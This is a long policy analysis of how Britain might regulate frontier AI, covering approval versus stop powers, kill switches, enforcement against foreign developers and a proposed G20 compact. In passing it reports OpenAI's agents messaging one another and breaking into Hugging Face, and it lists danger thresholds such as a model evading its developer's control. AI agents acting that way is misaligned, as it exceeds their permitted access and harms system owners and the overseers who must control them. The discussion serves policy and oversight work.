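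Good auditors will be scarce. If six developers each needed a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 specialists in total, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Yearly audits are also slow for this industry, because a December report may describe how Halden tested a model that it replaced in the spring.

Liability works best for losses like the wholesaler's, which money can repair. Halden has only £500 million, so it would lose no more for causing £100 billion of damage than for causing £1 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it little reason to guard against the larger disaster. Damages also can't bring back people who died in an epidemic, or recall the weights of an open model that helped someone start one.

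## Approval before release and the power to stop a model

Damages can't repair every kind of harm, so a government may want to prevent a dangerous release. Under an approval system, a developer can't release a frontier model until a regulator agrees, whereas under a stop power it can release the model unless a regulator intervenes.

The difference matters most when the regulator does nothing. Suppose Halden plans to launch a model on Friday and officials haven't finished reading its safety documents. Halden would have to wait under an approval system, but it could launch on schedule if officials only had the power to stop a model.

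### Who has to prove what

Suppose officials have read all the evidence and think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw. An approval law might require Halden to show that the chance is below 1 per cent, so Halden couldn't launch the model. A stop law might require the regulator to show that a serious flaw is more likely than not, so Halden could launch it. The two laws would produce opposite results for any estimate between 1 and 50 per cent.

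The best cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance of a serious flaw, H the harm it would cause, and B the benefit the country would lose if the regulator blocked a safe model. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

With H at £10 billion, as in the earlier illustration, and B at £500 million, the cut-off is about 5 per cent. If the possible harm is £100 billion, the cut-off falls to 0.5 per cent. Because the cut-off falls as the possible harm grows, this favours something close to an approval system for models that could cause a catastrophe, and a power to stop models that could cause only ordinary losses.

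A regulator will make mistakes under either system. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 models if one in 50 has a serious flaw and tests find half of those flaws but wrongly flag one safe model in 20.

| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 10 wrongly approved; the public is exposed, perhaps irreversibly | 10 rightly blocked |
| Safe model | 931 rightly approved | 49 wrongly blocked; users lose the benefits, often without knowing it |

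The regulator blocks 59 models here, and 49 of them are safe. A stricter test might catch 16 of the 20 dangerous models but wrongly flag one safe model in five. The regulator would then approve only 4 dangerous models but block 196 safe ones. Stopping six more dangerous models would prevent £60 billion of harm, so the stricter test would be worth having only if blocking a safe model cost less than about £410 million. In practice many developers would change the model and apply again, so the loss would usually come from a delay rather than from losing the whole product.

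Regulators have reason to fear wrongly approving a model more than wrongly blocking one, because the victims of a bad approval may be identifiable, while few people will ever know what a blocked model would have done for them. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found that regulators in general are "more likely to be blamed for failures than celebrated for supporting investment or innovation", according to Inside Housing's *Regulators may face trade-offs between standards and growth, Lords report warns*. The committee's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth* urged ministers to give political cover to any regulator they want to accept more risk.

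An approval system makes this caution easy, because officials can avoid blame by waiting. If they instead had the power to stop a model, they would have to act against a large company, perhaps on a few days' evidence and with a court case likely to follow, so they would probably intervene too rarely.

### The comparison with medicines

TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that society doesn't usually let a drug company decide privately whether it has tested its medicine enough. In Britain the company has to apply to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for a licence, with evidence that the drug works and is acceptably safe for a particular condition. It also needs permission before it tests the drug on people. The AI equivalent of permission for human trials would be control over risky training and internal use, which a licence for release alone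 would not cover.

But a medicine is the same substance in every packet and is licensed for named uses, while a frontier model can do almost anything and its developer may change it every few weeks. Drug researchers can count illnesses and side effects in real patients, but AI testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the worst harms. Criminals can also use a model against people who have never heard of it, whereas a drug mostly endangers the people who take it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model the way a drug company can recall a bad batch.

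AI models can't be recalled after release and can harm people who don't use them, which strengthens the case for checking them beforehand. But that check is much less reliable than a drug trial, because the models keep changing and the tests measure risk only indirectly.

### What the Commons committee proposed

The fullest British plan comes from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and put their claims to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified, with the remedies as the Society for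 Computers and Law (SCL) describes them.

| Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Ministers decide, accountable to Parliament and informed by AISI's evidence |
| No statutory power of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The regulator can require it |
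| Weak controls on training, internal deployment and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No duty to provide safety evidence before release | Developers of high-risk systems must substantiate their safety claims |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers must report incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services |
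| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clearer responsibility along the supply chain and better routes to redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

A new regulator, separate from AISI, would hold the legal powers. The committee also thought no single approach would be enough. It wanted the government to combine targeted laws with a duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

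Developers of high-risk systems would have to produce evidence, and the regulator could prohibit a release. But the remedies SCL describes do not clearly require the regulator's consent for every release, so this is not quite a licensing system. The Bill would therefore have to settle whether Halden could release a model if it had submitted its evidence and the regulator had not responded by launch day.

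The power to pause training and testing would close the largest gap in release-based rules. It would have applied when OpenAI's agents began sending one another messages, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's own staff failed to connect the warning signs, so a regulator could have used the power only if it had inspectors in the company or someone had told it what was happening.

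The committee also wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. The reach of this requirement depends on what counts as a material change. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-6 Astra part of a new always-on agent within a month of launch. If every such change counted, the regulator might have to review the same model all year, but if only further training counted, it would miss new tools that let the model reach more systems.

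### The government's answer

The government normally has two months to respond to a select committee, so its formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. It had not published one by early December, so Andy Burnham's statements on 30 November are the best guide to its thinking.

10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept. Under them, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. He hopes the G20 will agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency next year. He announced no British power to license or stop a model.

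The committee had warned ministers not to let seeking an international agreement delay safeguards at home. Burnham's plan runs that risk, because a G20 compact would need President Trump's support. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry".

### Emergency shutdown

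Ministers had already rejected an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed in May by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would have let them shut down a data centre or AI system that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have given as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. Before restarting, operators would have had to reduce the risk and begin monitoring for incidents.

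TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar power in September. He wanted a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, and stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort.

The government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true of a model running abroad, but it doesn't address an attacker or out-of-control agent using computers in Britain. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, had made that point in May. In Kelly's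 *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026), industry critics said that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology, which is a reason to do more than create a kill switch.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in about five hours, so a day's notice could be far too long. Ministers would need to act at once and defend the order in court afterwards. They would also need to know what to switch off, but OpenAI took eight days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Closing a whole data centre could cut off a hospital that uses it, so the law should require ministers to try to stop the individual system first.

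Two American bills deal separately with the legal power to stop a model and the technical means of doing so. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Britain would need both the power and the means, since an order achieves little if the company has no tested way to obey it. But "imminent" sets a high bar, which few officials would have considered met when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May.

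### Weak tests and false assurance

Current tests can't show that a frontier model is safe, so a regulator that had to approve or reject one would have little basis for approving it. The problem may get worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

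Tests are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, and a regulator needs evidence of danger before it stops a model. An approval system could also rely on questions that officials can answer, such as whether AISI had its full testing period, whether the developer has repaired the serious flaws, and whether it can monitor the model and withdraw it. A model could meet all these conditions and still be dangerous, but a developer could no longer launch one with a known serious flaw and no plan for dealing with it.

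Buyers might read too much into an approval. A hospital that sees a government licence may do fewer checks of its own, and a developer may cite the licence when someone sues. Careful wording of the approval would help. The board that oversaw Huawei's testing centre, for example, gave only limited assurance for several years while British networks kept using the company's equipment. An AI regulator could likewise publish what it had and had not checked, although the developer's advertisements would probably mention only the approval.

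### What delay costs, and who can afford it

Delay can hurt the people who defend computer systems. The British government has used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its systems, ITPro reports. Smith gives the example of a flaw that someone discovered in the programming language PHP in October, using OpenAI's tools. Experts estimate that 70 per cent of websites use PHP.

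How much a delay matters depends on which models attackers can already use. If they have an equally capable one, blocking a new model only holds back defenders. If the new model is much more capable than theirs, a few weeks in which only defenders can use it may be very valuable. An approval law should therefore allow supervised early access for defenders, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview. Someone would still have to choose which defenders get access, and a small water company might be left out.

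A costly approval process could also protect the largest developers from competition. OpenAI has called for compulsory safety rules, including rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar notes that rich companies can afford independent testing much more easily than others. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

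That figure covers businesses in general, and frontier developers are unusual. A £5 million review would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a £1 billion training project, but 50 per cent to the cost of a £10 million one. The law could exempt small projects unless the model had dangerous abilities. In 2024, a Lords committee similarly called for compulsory tests of high-risk, high-impact models but warned against rules that would shut out smaller innovators or limit open-source development, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

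Even with an exemption, big companies could still shape the rules to suit themselves. SCL reported that the Lords committee called this risk "real and growing". It would be greatest when officials wrote the detailed approval criteria, because much of the expertise they would need is inside the companies they would be regulating.

### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose Halden publishes its model's weights at 9 a.m. and the regulator orders it to stop at noon. By then 2,000 people have copies, so the order can only make the model harder for anyone else to find.

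A stop power is therefore useful for open-weight models only if the regulator can use it before publication, which it can do reliably only if developers have to ask for approval first. This is the strongest argument for requiring approval, even if closed models need something lighter. Testers would also have to examine the model as an attacker might change it, with its refusals trained away and new tools added, and disregard any filters that run on Halden's own servers.

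The law could require a period of closed use before a developer releases a model's weights. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, tests missed 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. If six months of closed use exposed 6 of those 10, only 4 would reach the public in a form that nobody could recall. These numbers are illustrative, and closed use would not reveal everything people could do after removing the safeguards.

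Requiring approval would make it harder to release open weights, which let researchers study a model directly and let a British company run it on its own computers without depending on a foreign supplier. Most open models are also far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the requirement should apply only above a threshold of dangerous capability. Even then, it would not undo the release of weights that a developer had already published abroad.

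### Between approval and free release

For closed models, a government could require staged release. Halden might first give its model to AISI, then to vetted defenders, then to a limited number of customers, and finally to everyone. At each stage the regulator could hold the model back if monitoring revealed a serious problem. Developers already do some of this voluntarily, but a company can skip a stage when a rival launches first.

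The stages should depend on how much people have used the model as well as how many days have passed. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, monitoring 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The regulator may therefore learn very little from a month in which a few cautious people use the model.

A fixed review period would limit how long the regulator could delay a launch. The regulator might have 30 days to object, with one extension if it gave reasons. If Halden heard nothing by the deadline, it could launch. American merger law similarly lets companies complete a large deal after a waiting period, usually unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court.

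An overworked regulator would let models through by default. With 12 frontier releases a year and 30 days to review each, a single team would have 360 days of work and could not review two models at once. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The regulator would need several teams, and its failure to respond should never count as permission to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

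Parliament could also make the powers lapse unless they were renewed. An order to withhold a model might expire after 14 days unless the regulator produced fresh evidence, so that a temporary precaution did not become a ban just because nobody reviewed it. The whole power might expire after three years unless Parliament voted to keep it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a similar clause in an American draft law, though its purpose is to limit regulation. The draft would override some state AI laws, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

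Expiry dates would force ministers to show that the powers were still useful, which matters because the technology may change completely in three years. But a company might try to wait for an order to expire, and Parliament might let a valuable power lapse because it was busy. A short order suits a flaw that the developer can fix in days, but if a danger will last until the model changes, the regulator should be able to set conditions that stay in force until the developer meets them.

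### Deciding how much risk is too much

A regulator can't use any of these powers consistently until it knows which risks justify a refusal. At present developers decide this for themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The law would need to define how serious a harm must be to count, as Illinois does in its definition of catastrophe. It would also need to say how likely such a harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable, and how strong the evidence must be before the regulator can act.

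AISI could define those limits as abilities that testers can look for. Obvious candidates are a model's ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended networks without human help, evade its developer's control, or do most of the work of building its own successor. The US representative Ro Khanna wants at least a temporary ban on AI that improves itself without human input, until the government has guardrails in place. His bill would also create criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an "unauthorized system", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

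A regulator should usually refuse to approve an open-weight model that reaches one of these capability thresholds, since anyone can remove its safeguards. It can still approve a closed model that reaches one if good safeguards and monitoring keep the risk low enough.

Loose definitions would cause problems. Mondaq reports that Sobel's separate bill to prohibit superintelligence defines it by its effects, as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. A lawyer could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra already qualifies, since it succeeded in every run of AISI's hardest cyber attack test. The bill might then ban a product that people already use and that few experts would call superintelligent.

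Technical experts can't settle these limits alone. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Even if the experts agreed, someone would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for better medicines or stronger cyber defences. Inside Housing reported that the Lords committee on regulators called decisions about who should bear which risks "fundamentally political". The Commons business committee also wants ministers to make these decisions.

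Some limits may not involve a calculation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to ban certain uses of AI because they are incompatible with human rights, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

Ideally, ministers would propose the thresholds in regulations, both Houses would vote on them, and AISI would design the tests. The regulator would decide individual cases, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Ministers should stay out of those cases because they also want the companies' investment. They could publish draft thresholds now, before any Bill is introduced. Otherwise the regulator would have to invent them during its first dispute, while a company waits to launch.

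## What the UK can enforce against developers based abroad

Parliament can write a law that applies to a developer based in San Francisco or Hangzhou. British data protection law, for example, covers foreign firms that offer services to people in Britain. Enforcing such a law is harder, because a regulator can act only through people, money or property that a British court can reach. It can't send inspectors into an American laboratory without American consent, and American courts generally won't collect another country's fines.

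In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information under the Online Safety Act, which applies to foreign websites with many British users. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay, and the company had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A £1 billion fine on a frontier developer would be just as hard to collect if the developer had no assets in Britain.

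### Where Britain has leverage

The UK's power to compel a developer depends on the developer's links with the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is owned by an American company. Anthropic is American and has a London office. DeepSeek is Chinese, publishes its models' weights and has no known office in the UK.

If a developer has a British subsidiary, a court can order the subsidiary to hand over documents it controls and can seize its assets if it doesn't pay a fine. But the parent may own the models and keep them on American computers, so the subsidiary could reply that it has no right to supply them. The law should therefore put the duty on the whole corporate group. Even then, if the fine was £1 billion and the subsidiary had £40 million, the regulator might collect only the £40 million, and the parent might close the office. Parliament could also make senior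 managers personally liable, as the Online Safety Act does for some failures to give Ofcom information, but it would be unfair to prosecute a manager in the UK for a decision the parent made abroad.

Control over sales probably gives Britain more leverage. Britain is the world's third-largest AI market, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, and Parliament could forbid a developer to sell a model there until it met its duties. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to stop dealing with a site, and an AI law could include similar orders. British regulators already pursue foreign AI products. Taylor Wessing reports that Ofcom and the data protection regulator investigated X's chatbot, Grok, in early 2026. The Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot, so in February the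 government announced amendments to extend it.

Italy's experience suggests that blocking a product can work. In March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over alleged breaches of data protection law. A month later, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI updated its privacy policy to explain its legal basis for using personal data and to include notices on model training and children's consent. But a developer gives up far less by changing a privacy policy than by delaying a launch.

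Users can also get around blocks. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific writing and found more use in countries where it was prohibited than elsewhere. Part of the study covered the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when no other major chatbot was public, so other products are unlikely to explain the result. A British block would likewise stop law-abiding businesses more reliably than criminals.

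Without a new Act, the government can make access for AISI a condition of buying a company's products, and a court can enforce the contract. Procurement rules would probably limit the condition to models the government buys, which would exclude unreleased prototypes. Ministers might also hesitate to cancel a contract for a service that the public uses.

A regulator with power over British data centres could order them to stop running a model, whoever made it. The order could cover a DeepSeek model that a British company had downloaded, but it would not affect DeepSeek itself. A developer could avoid the order by serving British customers from data centres in Ireland. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thinks that a large expansion of data centres, along with work on open-weight models, could help Britain narrow the gap with America and China. More data centres would also make the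 regulator's power more useful, because companies cannot quickly move them abroad.

Finally, the UK could reach developers abroad through the essential services that use their AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to these services. In February, Kanishka Narayan said this meant suppliers "so pivotal" that an outage would have serious cascading effects (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 12*, 2026). Few AI developers are likely to meet that test yet.

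An order under the government's proposed power over risky vendors would bind the vendor's British customer, such as a water company or hospital, so it would work even if the vendor ignored it. According to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026), the amendments that include this power would also require regulated AI services to prove that they can neither conduct nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No current test could prove this about a frontier model.

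| Point of contact | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary and staff | Strong, though the parent may control the models | Partial; the London office may hold few assets and no models | None known |
| Sales to British customers | Strong | Strong for a closed service | Weak, since anyone can download the weights free |
| Public contracts | Useful for models the government buys | Useful for models the government buys | Little, as it is unlikely to bid |
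| Cloud and data centres | Only for computers in Britain | Only for computers in Britain | Can stop British hosts, but not the developer |
| Essential services | Possible, if a regulator designates it as critical | Possible, if a regulator designates it as critical | Can ban British operators from using its models |

None of these would let Britain examine a DeepSeek model before the company published its weights. They would work against Anthropic in an ordinary dispute but might fail if the American government took the company's side. When the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled them for everyone. If British law had required Anthropic to give AISI the same models, it would have had to break one country's law, and it would probably have obeyed the country where its executives live. Google DeepMind could face the same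 conflict through its parent company. Parliament could at least require developers to tell AISI when a foreign government had blocked access, although American secrecy rules might prevent them from doing so.

### Delayed releases in Britain and the EU

When Elle Smith criticised the government's AI clause, she cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as evidence that regulation already delays British access to new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release with its American launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

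The shares Smith quoted, 11 per cent of releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, correspond to about 41 and 26 releases. GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently by adding the two markets together, so a model that arrived late in both would count twice. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product.

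GovAI identified data protection law, which Britain largely inherited from the EU, as the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text products. If regulation caused the same share of delays in both markets, it held up about 22 releases in Britain over eight years.

Smith is therefore right that regulation has delayed some models. But the study is weak evidence against a law on safety testing, because GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act or any other regulation outside data protection had caused delays. The study can't show that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are harmless either, because they had applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

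Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU market had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because the EU enforced its law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, how a law is applied may affect delays more than how much it requires, and British ministers could avoid some delay by publishing clear guidance before any testing duty took effect.

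The figures don't measure how much harm regulation does. A minor model that arrived a week late counts as much as a major one that never arrived, and the study puts no value on the privacy that the rules protected. It also uses the United States as its baseline, so it can't detect a delay that affected every country. Meta withheld or delayed about 15 per cent of its releases in Britain, more than twice the average, so its decisions have a large effect on the total. The researchers had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and companies may prefer to blame regulation for a product that wasn't ready. The study has not gone through formal peer review.

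Some details suggest that the delays did little harm. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus when it was the top model, but European software developers could use it from the start. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no cases of companies delaying or withholding a public release in either market. They suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier than regulation.

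*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. This is reasonable advice, and the government could follow it by continuing to count delays after any British law took effect.

### Comply, delay, leave or call Washington

A developer facing a British testing duty might simply comply, since it already has to give European officials much of the same information and sending AISI a copy would take little extra work. But companies do not always comply fully with European rules. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the training data summaries that the AI Act requires. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL acknowledged that OpenAI might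 not need a second summary if Sol was built on Luna. Disputes like this would be common in the first years of a British law too.

A developer is more likely to delay its British release than to withdraw completely. If the duty applied only before a model went on sale in Britain, a developer could launch in America and let AISI test the model afterwards. British customers would have to wait for the model, while criminals abroad could already use it against them. The law could prevent this by requiring testing before the first release anywhere in the world, but that would raise the developer's costs and make it more willing to withdraw.

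Ministers should avoid a long testing delay that applies worldwide, because it could give a developer reason to leave the British market. As an illustrative example, suppose a developer has annual revenue of £50 billion, of which £1 billion comes from Britain. It launches three models a year, testing delays each launch by a month, and each delay costs it a tenth of that month's revenue in the markets affected. Delaying only the British launches would cost about £25 million a year, so the developer would stay. Delaying every launch worldwide would cost about £1.25 billion, more than all its British revenue, so it would do better to leave. Ministers could instead require access early enough for testing to finish before the planned launch.

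Developers also have reasons to stay that this calculation omits. They recruit researchers in London and benefit from AISI's free testing. In October 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines, according to The Indian Express. That summer, AI companies had offered the G7 governments a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept it only if the resulting standards are enforceable. A company that wants common standards has reason to help shape Britain's, which would be harder after leaving.

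A developer that disliked the law could also ask the American government to oppose it. This may be the most effective response, because it can stop a law before Parliament passes it. In early 2025, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that fear of a backlash from the new American administration had repeatedly delayed a bill that would have required companies to give AISI their models. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies.

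Britain has a lot to lose in a dispute with the United States over a testing law. In September 2026 the two countries announced a partnership on military AI that is also meant to protect critical infrastructure. Neither government would gain from abandoning that work, but Britain depends on American models and intelligence far more than American officials depend on AISI. An American threat might therefore persuade British ministers to weaken a law that the developers could accept.

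### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants to deal with this through his proposed Manchester Compact. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, after its Miami summit in December 2026, and leaders would agree the compact when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. In full, the four guardrails that 10 Downing Street lists are:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
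2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles are close to duties that Parliament could already write. The first would need a definition of adequate control, and no regulator could test the fourth, which is an aim. Lord Clement-Jones told a conference that the principles still needed a great deal of work, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. Burnham's team had worked on them over the weekend before he presented them to MPs.

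AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget adds £500 million for testing and cyber defence to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. Britain could spend this on more testers and better test networks without foreign approval, but it can't buy access to a model that the American government wants to keep in the United States.

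An international agreement could provide that access. If the US government agreed not to let its own reviews delay AISI's, British testers would no longer depend on a minister persuading the White House. American officials could also inspect an American laboratory during training, and the Chinese government could require DeepSeek to test a model before publishing the weights. If every large market required the same test before a model's first release, a developer would gain nothing by launching elsewhere first.

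But a G20 compact would not be a law, so Britain would need its own legislation even if the compact succeeded. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles for each country to put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The banking reforms could also use institutions that already existed: national bank regulators and an international committee to coordinate them. Even so, the committee published its main new rules on bank capital in 2010 and phased them in until 2019.

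### The American position and the middle powers

In September 2026, G20 members backed the American-led Carolina Principles. The principles call on governments to use sector-specific rules and avoid creating new AI governance bodies, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that they favour rules aimed at demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. Trump planned to have leaders adopt them in December, just before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

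The principles leave Parliament free to legislate, but they call for closer cooperation between governments and companies in vetting new technology. AISI's testing fits that description, unlike the new regulator that the Commons business committee proposed or a power to stop a model because of harm it might cause.

The G20 works by consensus, so one member can weaken or block an agreement. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than countries with none. Other members can go ahead without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when it stayed away and declined to join the leaders' declaration (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). But an agreement without the United States would not bind the US government, whose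 cooperation AISI most needs.

A smaller group of countries would still have some leverage through the revenue developers earn there. In the earlier illustration, a developer would give up £1 billion of British revenue to avoid delays costing £1.25 billion. If a group of countries with the same rules provided a quarter of its revenue, leaving would cost it £12.5 billion, and complying would be cheaper.

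Countries that want to control frontier models may be forming a group without Britain. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control these models, in a statement led by Norway and Finland and signed by Canada, Australia and Singapore, among others. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted Britain's absence and urged it to help coordinate these countries. The computer scientist Wendy Hall warned that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside if they could, according to mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). The article also cites a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said ministers feared formal agreements might alienate the White House.

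### The cost of waiting for a compact

British officials seem to accept that a treaty is a long way off. According to enikos.gr, some favour starting with technical standards that companies would largely police themselves and leaving formal regulation until later. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, thought fully formed standards would take years. No separate session on AI was expected at the G20 summit in Miami, and a former British G20 negotiator expected detailed talks only in 2027.

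Burnham himself has said that November 2027 would be too late. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five times as long by then as in early December 2026. Each country would still have to turn the principles into law. The American government could also refuse at the last moment, and Britain would then have spent a year negotiating and would still have placed no duty on any developer.

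Legislating first could also anger the US government and make it less willing to negotiate. That risk is greatest for a power to block American products and much smaller for a duty to report incidents, which California already imposes on many of the same companies. Parliament could pass a reporting duty while the talks continued, and British negotiators could then show other governments a working law and the findings from its first reports.
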